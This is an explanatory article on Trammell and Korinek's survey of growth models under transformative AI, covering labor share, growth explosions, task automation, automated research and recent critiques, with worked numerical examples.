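# Trammell and Korinek's survey "Economic Growth under Transformative AI"

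## What the survey is and how it classifies the effects of AI

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020) surveys economic models of advanced artificial intelligence. It follows the growth of total output, the wages of human workers, and the labor share, which is the fraction of output that workers receive as wages. Trammell and Korinek put models by many economists into a common notation and simplified some of them, so that readers can see which assumption about AI leads to which outcome.

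Trammell is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and a research scholar at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Korinek was joining its economic research team, on leave from the university. All the working-paper versions of the survey predate that move.

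The survey was written for futurists who expect AI to set off an economic "singularity" but seldom use the tools of economics, and for economists, who seldom apply those tools to such extreme outcomes. Trammell and Korinek attribute the economists' reluctance to the profession's habit of studying only models in which long-run growth is constant. Even Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose 2019 paper supplied much of the survey's material, gave less attention to one case partly because it led to explosive growth.

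The survey describes possible long-run outcomes without assigning them numerical probabilities. In the October 2023 text, Trammell and Korinek (2023) refer readers who want a number to Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave about a 50% chance that growth would rise at least tenfold if human-level AI arrived this century. Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) do make some judgments in words, such as writing in the 2025 text that rapid growth with a collapsing labor share will probably come at some point. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the near term, with three scenarios for 2026 to 2030.

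### The versions

Trammell and Korinek first circulated the survey in October 2020 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute at Oxford. The PDF with the October 2020 cover now contains a text dated 3 February 2023, so some of its wording may be more than two years newer than the cover. The lists of possible outcomes for growth and wages existed by February 2021, when the institute posted the introduction to *Economic growth under transformative AI* online (Global Priorities Institute, 2021). That introduction did not yet call the two kinds of growth explosion "Type I" and "Type II", and its outline had no separate section on automating goods production and research together.

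The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American outlet for prepublication economics papers, issued the survey as a working paper in October 2023. Trammell and Korinek wrote a new introduction based on the historical record of growth and moved the explanation of some basic economics to an appendix, but left the table of scenarios unchanged. These texts from 2020 to 2023 form the long version.

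The revision, dated September 2025, is much shorter and largely new. Its title page refers non-economists to the older text for explanations of the basic concepts. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the survey in 2026 (volume 18(1), pages 589–611), according to the paper's NBER page.

### The economics behind the models

A production function is a formula that gives output Y from the amounts of capital K (machines, buildings, computers) and labor L. The survey generally assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labor doubles output.

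The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more unit of labor. In a competitive market the wage equals this marginal product, because if a firm pays a worker less than the worker adds, another firm gains by offering more. The labor share is the wage times the number of workers, divided by output. If 100 workers earn 6 each in an economy that produces 900, the labor share is 600/900, or two-thirds. If output later rises tenfold while wages only triple, the labor share falls to 1,800/9,000, or 20%, even though workers are richer.

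Whether something like this happens depends mostly on how easily capital can replace labor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to the other, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by ε%. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they get cheaper. Perfect substitutes are at the other extreme, and buyers take whichever is cheaper.

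The elasticity also determines whether an input's owners receive a larger or smaller share of income when the input becomes more plentiful. A 1% rise in an input's relative supply lowers its relative price by (1/ε)%. If ε = 0.5, the price falls by 2% and the owners' share shrinks. If ε = 2, the price falls by only 0.5% and their share grows. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the first case with food, which took up a larger share of people's income when it was scarce. They illustrate the second with factory goods, which replaced handmade ones so readily that people spent a larger share of their income on them as they became abundant.

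Most of the survey's models use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

Here A is capital-augmenting technology, and raising it has the same effect as adding capital. B is labor-augmenting technology, and raising it has the same effect as adding workers. When ρ is negative (ε below 1), capital and labor are gross complements, and the scarcer one limits output. When ρ is positive (ε above 1), they are gross substitutes, and either can sustain growth alone. Perfect substitutes have ρ = 1. The borderline case ρ = 0 requires a separate formula, the Cobb-Douglas function Y = (AK)^α(BL)^(1−α), in which capital's share of income is fixed at α and labor's at 1 − α.

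The table below holds effective labor BL at 100 and lets effective capital AK grow. Each column is best read from top to bottom, because absolute levels are not comparable across columns.

| Effective capital | Output and labor share, ρ = −1 | Output and labor share, ρ = 0.5 | Output and labor share, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50; 50% | 400; 50% | 200; 50% |
| 900 | 90; 90% | 1,600; 25% | 1,000; 10% |
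| 10,000 | 99; 99% | 12,100; 9% | 10,100; 1% |

With ρ = −1, a hundredfold increase in capital less than doubles output, which can never exceed 100. Labor is the bottleneck and receives nearly all income. With positive ρ, output rises without limit as capital grows, and the labor share shrinks.

Capital and labor appear to be complements in real economies. Trammell and Korinek, citing a 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues, put today's elasticity of substitution between them at no more than one. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed what are now called the "Kaldor facts": over long periods, output per person in industrial countries grows at a roughly constant rate, and labor's share of income stays roughly constant. Capital's share has been about one-third.

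Accumulating capital cannot explain both facts. If ρ is negative, growth in AK alone makes output level off at BL, as in the table, and pushes capital's share toward zero. The standard explanation is that B grows by about 2% a year. As long as people save enough for capital to keep pace, output, effective capital and effective labor all grow at the same rate, and the shares stay constant. Firms also have a reason to direct invention toward raising B, because they gain most from improving the scarcer input.

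The Kaldor facts are patterns of the industrial age and need not hold forever. World growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, and Trammell and Korinek note that the labor share has drifted down in recent decades.

### Growth: levels, rates and explosions

The long version of the survey classifies growth outcomes more finely than the usual "faster" or "slower". AI may leave the path of output unchanged, or shift the level of output up or down without affecting the growth rate afterwards. It may also lower the growth rate, perhaps below zero, or raise it permanently, as the Industrial Revolution did.

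There are also two more extreme categories, both kinds of acceleration, with names taken from Aghion, Jones and Jones. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, growth accelerates so fast that the equations give infinite output at a finite date.

A made-up economy shows the differences. It starts with an output of 100 and, without AI, grows by 2% a year, compounded continuously.

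| Effect of AI | Output in year 25 | Year 49 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 266 | 739 |
| Level 10% higher, same growth rate | 181 | 293 | 813 |
| Growth rate raised to 4% | 272 | 710 | 5,460 |
| Type I: growth rate starts at 2% and itself grows by 2% a year | 191 | 528 | 59,500 |
| Type II: growth rate starts at 2% and rises in proportion to output | 200 | 5,000 | no value |

A 10% gain in the level of output raises it by 10% permanently, while two extra percentage points of annual growth multiply it more than sevenfold within a century. In the Type I row, growth reaches about 15% a year by year 100. In the Type II row, the first doubling takes 25 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Output would therefore double infinitely many times within 50 years, and the formula has no meaning after that.

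Trammell and Korinek regard both infinite output and endless exponential growth, even at the ordinary 2% a year, as physically impossible. They claim that the economy might follow one of these paths for a while, until something like land or energy becomes scarce enough to stop it.

The labels describe how a path would end if nothing stopped it. In the example, the Type II path does not overtake steady 4% growth until about year 40, when output is nearly five times its starting level. If growth hit a limit before then, the economy with the less extreme label would have been richer almost throughout. So a label is of little use for predicting how much growth there will be without a rough idea of where the limits lie.

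### Wages and the labor share

The long version has four possibilities for wages. They may fall, rise more slowly than output per worker (so the labor share declines), rise at the same rate (so the share stays constant), or rise faster (so the share grows). Because the wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker, wages can either rise or fall when the share collapses. Workers could become very rich in absolute terms while receiving almost none of total output, or they could end up with wages near zero.

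Most of the models assume that everyone who wants a job has one. Where a model implies a very low wage, Trammell and Korinek suggest that mass unemployment may be the more realistic outcome, since many people would not work for so little.

### From 25 scenarios to 12

Both versions end their analysis with a summary table. The long version's table lists 25 scenarios, most of them linked to individual papers. AI permanently raises the growth rate in eleven scenarios, produces a Type I explosion in five, and produces a Type II explosion in four. Of the other five, two leave growth unchanged, one raises only the level of output, one lowers only the level of output, and one lowers the growth rate by weakening the incentive to innovate. These counts reflect which models economists happened to write, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

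The revision has 12 scenarios, grouped by whether AI automates production, research and development (R&D), or both. The symbols also changed. A single plus sign marks a one-time rise in the level of output in the long version, but a higher long-run growth rate in the revision. The revision also replaces Types I and II with D for double-exponential growth, the main example of Type I, and H for hyperbolic growth, which is Type II.

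Much of the shortening comes from fixing assumptions that the long version left open. In the long version, making capital a gross substitute for labor only raises the growth rate if technology stands still, but produces a Type I explosion if capital-augmenting technology keeps improving. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek assume throughout that technology improves and that inventors switch from augmenting labor to augmenting capital, so only the explosive case remains. The revision also omits the rows for scenarios in which AI acts by changing how much people save. No row now has AI clearly reducing output or growth, though the effect is ambiguous in the row where competition between innovators limits research.

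The revision also differs in tone from the 2020 version, whose subtitle described it as a guide to a "vast range of possibilities". The revision opens with findings that the authors call robust. If capital becomes a gross substitute for labor in production, growth speeds up dramatically and the labor share falls toward zero. Automating R&D alone has a less certain effect, and wages could rise or fall. Only the finding about production is a firm prediction about direction. "Robust" here means that the result holds across most standard models once AI has made capital a good enough substitute for labor, which leaves open how likely AI is to do so.

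The definition of transformative AI shifted in a similar way. In October 2023, Trammell and Korinek defined it by its results, as AI that broke one or both of the Kaldor facts. In the revision, they define it by its mechanism, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital alone can drive growth. AI that sped up growth only through research would count under the earlier definition, but it would count under the later one only if it also led to machines that could replace workers in production.

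The robust finding about production follows partly from the newer definition. If capital can drive growth on its own, it follows almost immediately that a shortage of workers no longer holds output back. The models are still needed to show how fast output then grows and what happens to the labor share.

The definition also differs from that of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the revision defines as AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI could fail to be transformative in this sense if production still needed human physical labor, or if machines that could do that labor cost more than the workers.

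## Automating production: when capital can drive growth on its own

While capital and labor are gross complements, output cannot outgrow effective labor for long. To see what changes when AI makes ρ positive, it helps to rewrite the CES production function as

Y = AK × [1 + (BL/AK)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Suppose effective capital AK grows faster than effective labor BL, so that the ratio BL/AK falls toward zero. If ρ is positive, (BL/AK)^ρ also falls toward zero, the bracket approaches 1, and output approaches AK.

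With positive ρ, growth depends on saving. If people save a fraction s of output and turn it into capital, the capital stock rises by about sAK a year, so capital and output both grow at the rate sA. In the long version, Trammell and Korinek take this result from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. Long-run growth is now the larger of sA and the growth rate of B, rather than the smaller, as it was with negative ρ.

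For example, let s = 0.25 and A = 0.4, so that 100 units of capital produce 40 units of output a year. People save 10 of those 40, and capital grows by 10% a year. If B grows by 2% a year, the economy grows by 2% a year while labor is the bottleneck and by 10% once it is not. Output then doubles about every 7 years instead of every 35. These figures ignore depreciation. If 5% of the capital stock wore out each year, the 10% growth rate would fall to 5%.

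So far technology A has been constant. If A instead grows by 2% a year, the result is a Type I explosion. The growth rate of capital, sA, rises from 10% to 20% after 35 years and to 40% after 70. Capital multiplies about 160-fold in the first 35 years, compared with 33-fold if A is constant.

In the revision, Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions, even if people respond to their new wealth by saving less, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration. The return on saving equals A, and savers choose to have their consumption grow at the rate (A − δ)/η, where δ measures impatience and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If A rises exponentially, the growth rate of consumption rises too, unless η also increases without limit and quickly enough.

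Nordhaus also studied how consumers' spending choices could accelerate growth. Computing has become cheaper very quickly, but people spend a shrinking share of their budgets on computer-produced goods if they do not readily substitute them for other goods. If AI made the two kinds of goods close enough substitutes, consumption growth could rise by the full rate at which computing gets cheaper, which would be a large increase but not a growth explosion.

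### Robots that become worth building

None of this requires a sudden invention, since machines that can replace workers might already be possible but too expensive. The revision has a simple model of this case, based on 2001 work by the economist Robin Hanson. Each unit of capital can be either equipment for workers or a robot that does the work of θ people. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of equipment and work, with exponent α on equipment.

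If all capital is equipment, one more unit of it adds αY/K to output. One more worker adds (1 − α)Y/L, so one more unit of capital in robot form adds θ(1 − α)Y/L. Robots are the better investment once

K/L > α/(θ(1 − α)).

With α at one-third, firms start building robots when capital per worker reaches half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker. If such a robot costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000. Capital per worker that starts at $250,000 and grows by 2% a year reaches this threshold in 35 years, even if robots never become cheaper. If the price of a robot halves, the economy reaches the threshold immediately. After that, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin, and growth follows the pattern above.

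Trammell and Korinek expect rapid growth at some point whether or not AI advances quickly, because rising wages eventually make it profitable to use any machine that can do all human work, as long as people can build it at some finite cost.

Hanson's rough calibration, reported in the survey's long version, assumes that the productivity of capital doubles every two years, somewhat slower than computer chips have historically improved. Growth is 4.3% a year before robots are worth building and 45% afterwards. A fixed supply of land keeps the second rate constant instead of explosive. In the survey's simplified version of the model, both rates are proportional to the speed at which capital improves, so the tenfold jump depends less on the assumed speed than the 45% figure does.

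In a 2017 paper, Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray studied a different obstacle, which is that making robots also takes labor. In their model, as the long version describes it, capital and labor are gross complements both in making goods and in producing robot services. A unit of robot services replaces one worker in making goods but only D workers in producing more robot services, where D is less than 1.

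If only humans can produce robot services, robots raise the limit on output but cannot sustain growth, because human labor still limits the supply of robot services. Growth can last only if one unit of robot services can produce more than one new unit. Suppose an extra worker with plenty of machinery can produce five units. If a robot is a tenth as productive as a worker (D = 0.1), it produces half a unit in the same job, and the process cannot sustain itself. If D is 0.3, it produces one and a half units, and output can grow indefinitely at a rate proportional to saving. Mookherjee and Ray call this the "von Neumann singularity condition", after the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines.

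Consumption can grow more slowly than the stock of machines. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines reproduce themselves but making consumer goods still requires labor, which combines with capital in a Cobb-Douglas function. Consumption then grows at αsA. In the example above, with α at one-third, capital grows by 10% a year and consumption by 3.3%. If capital and labor are gross complements in making consumer goods, consumption still cannot grow faster than effective labor.

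### When automation reduces saving

Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff reached the opposite conclusion in 2012, with a model in which better robots make the economy poorer. Each person lives for two periods. The young work and save half their wages, and the old spend everything they have, including their capital. Output is the square root of the product of equipment and labor. Robots can supply labor.

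The long version gives the equations, and a numerical example shows the mechanism. With 100 workers and robots just short of being useful, output is 25, wages total 12.5, and the young save 6.25. If robots then become four times as productive, output rises to 31.25 in the first period, but competition from robots halves total wages to 6.25. The young save only 3.125, and output falls to 18.75 in the next period and stays there. Further improvements in robots push output down toward 12.5.

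The result depends on who saves. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues showing that people who live mainly on income from capital save more than people who live mainly on wages. Moving income from workers to owners should then raise saving and growth. Governments could also offset the result by subsidizing investment or by transferring money from the old to the young. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), the way saving responds accounts for the whole difference between the two growth rates in a recent model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania.

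### Automating one task at a time

The models so far treat work as a single thing that machines either can or cannot do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones divide production into many tasks and treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of any one holds back the rest. Capital can perform a fraction b of the tasks, and only people can perform the others.

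If capital is plentiful, firms spread it evenly over the automated tasks and spread workers evenly over the rest. With ρ = −1, output is

Y = 1/[b²/K + (1 − b)²/L].

As capital grows without limit, the first term in the bracket disappears and output approaches a ceiling of L/(1 − b)². This ceiling is 4L when b = 0.5, 100L when b = 0.9 and 10,000L when b = 0.99. If automation stops at 99% of tasks, the economy becomes far richer, but growth eventually ends.

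Automating a task therefore has the same effect as labor-augmenting technology, even though machines take over the task. When b rises from 0.5 to 0.99, each remaining task gets fifty times as many workers, and only a fiftieth as many tasks remain to hold back output. Together these changes raise the ceiling 2,500-fold. Steady automation also produces steady growth. If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, as long as capital keeps pace. Ordinary growth over the past two centuries could have come from automation.

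Output can grow rapidly for a long time even if it has a ceiling. An economy near the ceiling of 4L that automated 99% of its tasks could grow by 10% a year for almost 80 years before reaching its new, higher ceiling.

Growth becomes permanent if firms can automate every task, because output then depends on capital alone. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek add a result by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which shows that capital can drive growth even while some tasks still require people, but only as long as automation stays ahead of capital accumulation. During that time, there is too little capital to automate every task that machines could do, so people and machines work on the same tasks.

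### New tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo object that the list of tasks is not fixed. Technology has created new jobs, such as web developer and data scientist, while automating old ones. In their 2018 model, new tasks that only people can do replace old tasks that machines have taken over, and workers are more productive at the new ones. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, growth and the labor share stay constant.

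That balance could correct itself. If inventors automate too much, firms lack the capital to use all the new machines, so further automation brings little profit. If they create too many new tasks, capital is concentrated in a narrow range of old ones, and automation becomes more profitable. The long version also describes cases in which the balance fails because one kind of research is much easier than the other.

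It matters that the new tasks replace old ones, because when tasks are complements, adding more spreads workers more thinly. In the example with ρ = −1 and b = 0.9, adding a tenth more tasks lowers the ceiling from 100L to 25L. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the same point and instead treats innovation as finding new ways to do tasks that have always existed.

In the revision, Trammell and Korinek answer that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that have all of them can also do any new task a person could do. This is a strong reply about the long run, provided the machines are also cheap enough. But it gives little indication of timing, and Trammell and Korinek accept that full automation may be much further away than a count of today's tasks that AI can do would suggest.

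### Natural resources

Even if machines can do all the work, they need energy, materials and space. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek represent these as a fixed resource that receives a constant share of income. Let α be capital's share and g the growth rate of general technology. Output growth equals g plus α times the growth rate of capital. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so output grows at the rate g/(1 − α).

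The multiplier 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income, is 1.5 at today's share of about 33%. If machines replace labor and 5% of income goes to natural resources, capital's share rises to 95% and the multiplier to 20. With technology improving by 1% a year, growth then rises from 1.5% to 20% a year. The fixed supply of natural resources prevents a Type I explosion as long as technology improves at a constant rate.

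If the resource is a gross complement to everything else, growth eventually stops altogether. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off. Payments for natural resources make up less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, and sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. Rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them.

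These figures are less reassuring for very fast growth. If energy use grew by 20% a year along with output, in under 50 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. Trammell and Korinek also note that the resource share may have stayed low only because technology kept making resources go further, and that replacing energy with other inputs is much harder over short periods than over long ones. An economy that doubled every four years would have little time to adjust.

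### Weak links and slow adoption

Most of the recent criticism concerns speed. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth, and they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies within the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Over 15 years, an economy doubles if it grows 4.7% a year and becomes ten times larger if it grows 16.6% a year.

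Moll and Imas have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. In their view, double-digit growth that soon would require five things at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on the goods that machines produce, instead of shifting to goods that still need human work or scarce materials. Firms would need customers and would have to invest. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave most of the gain intact, and automated research would have to speed up technology enormously. Moll and Imas take no position on 2080 or 2100.

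In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because people still do the other parts of the job. The task model gives the same result. With ρ = −1, an unlimited supply of tasks that account for 2% of income raises output by only about 2%, if nothing else changes. Output doubles if the tasks account for half of income and rises tenfold if they account for 90%, so most of the gain comes near the end of the process.

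Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how strong these links are. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the private sector's later growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) would not have occurred. In the March 2026 version of their paper, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060.

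The dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic", and labeled the March numbers preliminary. They issued the paper through the NBER on 23 November 2026.

Other models give much faster growth from partial automation. Growth in Epoch AI's GATE model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated just 30% of tasks, according to the organization's *AI and explosive growth redux*. The task model above helps explain how this can be consistent with weak links. With ρ = −1, automating 30% of the remaining tasks roughly doubles the ceiling on output. Provided capital kept up, this would add about 2.4% a year to growth if it took 30 years, and about 18% if it took 4. So the two sides can agree on how tasks fit together but disagree widely about growth, because they expect automation to proceed at different speeds.

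Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. That conclusion is weaker than a forecast of explosive growth, and it is consistent with Moll and Imas's doubts about the next 15 years.

Slow adoption delays the survey's result but does not contradict it, because the result is not tied to a date. Even Jones writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic since June 2026, after finishing the essay.) The long-run conclusion would fail if some essential task always required people, or if customers always insisted on human work for part of what they buy and would not accept a substitute. Moll and Imas's point about spending could therefore matter well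 beyond their 15-year horizon.

### Evidence so far

Nordhaus looked for signs that an acceleration had begun. If capital were becoming a gross substitute for labor, growth and capital's share of income should both be rising. If consumers were driving the acceleration, they should be spending a growing share of their income on computer-produced goods. On balance, the evidence went against both hypotheses.

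In the revision, Trammell and Korinek report that growth is still not rising and that information technology's share of the capital stock is not growing rapidly. Capital's share of income has risen modestly at most, probably for reasons that have little to do with AI. Unpublished work by one of them extends Nordhaus's tests to 2025 and reaches the same conclusions. It also finds little sign that the industries making robots and computers are starting to drive explosive growth on their own.

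In more recent American data, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find a boom in data centers and rapid adoption of AI, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. Their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, is based mostly on analysis completed in June. They judge that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity growth so far, and attribute the recent pickup in that growth mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

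These tests are better at showing whether an acceleration has started than how close one is. In Hanson's model, growth stays ordinary until robots become worth building. The ratio of a machine's price to the wage of the worker it can replace would give earlier warning than the growth rate.

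## Automating research: when growth would become explosive

The models of automated production take improvements in technology as given, but people produce those improvements through research, which AI could also do. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone is more likely than automating production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but it could also have a more explosive effect than any in the previous section.

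They start from a standard equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

g_A ∝ A^(−β) L^λ

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology A, L is the number of researchers, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The parameter β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once technology has doubled. The parameter λ is the return to adding researchers. If λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, partly because they duplicate each other's work. (The long version writes 1 − φ for β.)

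As long as β is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth in technology. For that growth to stay constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. This gives g_A = g_L × λ/β, where g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If λ/β is one-third and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year. The number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, so steady growth eventually requires a growing population.

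### When machines do the research

Now suppose that capital becomes a gross substitute for labor in research, while making goods still requires people. Research effort then depends on capital K instead of L. Labor still limits production, so output is roughly proportional to AL, and capital grows in line with output. Putting AL in place of the researchers gives

g_A ∝ A^(−β) (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) L^λ.

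Better technology still makes the next idea harder to find, but it also raises output, which pays for more machines to do research. When research alone is automated, the singularity condition is that λ is greater than β. The gain in research effort then outweighs the growing difficulty, and growth accelerates even with a constant population.

To see why the equation then gives infinite output at a finite date, let x = λ − β and hold the population constant. The solution is

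A(t) = A₀ / (1 − x·g₀·t)^(1/x),

where A₀ and g₀ are the level and growth rate of technology at the start. The bracket reaches zero after 1/(x·g₀) years. With x = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, that is 100 years. Technology first doubles after 29 years and doubles again 21 years later, and each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. This is a Type II explosion.

If λ equals β, growth is constant when the population is constant and double-exponential when the population grows steadily. If λ is less than β, a constant population cannot sustain exponential growth. A note to the revision's summary table sorts these cases by whether λ/(λ − β) is below, equal to or above 1. This appears to be a mistake for λ/β, because λ/(λ − β) cannot equal 1 when β is positive.

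### Estimates of λ/β

When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can estimate it from past data. The revision draws on three studies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared productivity with research effort across the whole economy and in particular industries. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) corrected for the fall in researchers' average ability as a larger share of the population went into research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) reviewed progress in AI software.

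| Field | λ/β | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | Technology grew about a third as fast as research effort |
| Whole economy, corrected for ability | about 3/5 | Effective research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | Chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months, while the research workforce grew a fifth as fast |
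| AI software | above 1 | The computation needed for a given ability halved about every year, while the number of AI researchers grew slightly more slowly |

For AI, the estimate of 3/5 is probably more relevant than 1/3, because a lab can run many copies of its best model, avoiding the fall in average ability. The two estimates above 1 are less reliable because they assume that progress in a field doesn't depend on ideas from outside it. The software estimate also leaves out inputs other than researchers, so if computer scientists made progress partly because they had more and more computing power for experiments, the true ratio is lower.

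The ratio also doesn't determine when the explosion would come. It equals 5 if λ = 1 and β = 0.2, but also if λ = 0.1 and β = 0.02. Starting from 2% growth, the explosion would come after about 63 years in the first case and 625 in the second. Trammell and Korinek note that one cannot tell from data of this kind whether both parameters are high or both are low.

Automation might change the parameters λ and β. It could raise λ because extra computing power can go into one larger system, whereas human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues suggested in 2019 that ideas get harder to find partly because a human mind cannot consider large combinations of existing ideas at once. Large AI models might handle larger combinations, which would lower β.

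Automating research does not make growth explosive if λ/β stays at one-third or three-fifths. At one-third, it raises long-run growth from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half. With the population growing by 1% a year, that is a rise from 0.33% to 0.5%. At three-fifths, growth rises from 0.6% to 1.5%.

A period of fast growth could still come first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, and five more years at the same pace would multiply it 64-fold. Information-processing equipment makes up less than 2% of US GDP, so investment in it could grow a great deal before a shortage of people to build chips held it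 back. The acceleration would last if the burst of research produced machines that could replace workers in production.

### Automating production as well

Once capital also contributes to making goods, the condition for an explosion becomes easier to meet. Suppose that

Y ∝ AK^α and g_A ∝ A^(−β) K^ξ,

where ξ is capital's exponent in research. It equals λ if machines can do all the research, and is smaller if people still do part of it. If capital grows in proportion to output, K ∝ AK^α, so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the research equation gives

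g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

The exponent is positive, and growth is explosive, if (ξ/β)/(1 − α) is greater than 1. The table gives this ratio for the two whole-economy estimates, assuming machines do all the research.

| Capital's role in production | ξ/β = 1/3 | ξ/β = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| None that raises long-run output (α = 0) | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| As today (α = 1/3) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Machines replace labor, natural resources receive 5% of income (α = 0.95) | 6.7 | 12 |

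Automated production makes such a difference because of the multiplier 1/(1 − α), which also appeared in the case of fixed natural resources. With α = 0, a 1% improvement in technology eventually gives research 1% more capital. With α = 0.95, the same improvement eventually gives research 20% more capital, because the extra output is invested in machines that produce still more output. In both cases, ideas get harder to find at the same rate.

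With α at 0.95, growth becomes explosive if ξ/β exceeds 0.05. Even if λ/β is only one-third, this happens once capital accounts for more than 15% of the exponent on research effort. So if machines take over production, growth can become explosive even if research is far from fully automated. If no fixed resource limits production (α = 1), any positive ξ is enough.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the underlying argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). With existing ideas, doubling all workers and machines doubles output, and better ideas raise output further. If investment can also produce more "workers", standard research-based models give explosive growth. Something similar may have happened before. In 1993, Michael Kremer used equations of this form, with people in place of capital, to explain why population growth accelerated over the past million years. In his model, more people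 have more ideas, which raise output and allow the population to grow.

If ξ/β is one-third, a natural resource that is hard to replace would end the acceleration only once its share of all income reached one-third, far above its share today.

### Limits on automated research

The research equation implies that enough researchers can achieve any speed of progress. Some growth models cap the rate of progress, however many researchers there are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements several times over. AI research has the same problem, since training a model involves computations that have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers are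 also useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and combine their results.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", tools that let more researchers work productively at once, such as accurate simulators or software for coordinating AI agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition doesn't change. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

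This weakens the case based on the software estimate. In Trammell's model, a ratio below 1 still rules out an explosion in AI research on a fixed stock of computers, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell nevertheless thinks an explosion is probable. AIs doing research may also be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, although this could be a one-time gain. Researchers have barely studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and measuring the team size at which extra agents stop helping.

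Even if rapid progress is technically possible, private firms may not pay for it. An innovator profits from a better process only until someone else improves on it, and if innovations came ever faster, that period would shrink toward zero. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which partly automating research lowers growth. In their model, innovation takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the monopoly that rewards work on the other stage. This limit on growth is weaker than a technical one, because governments could pay for the research.

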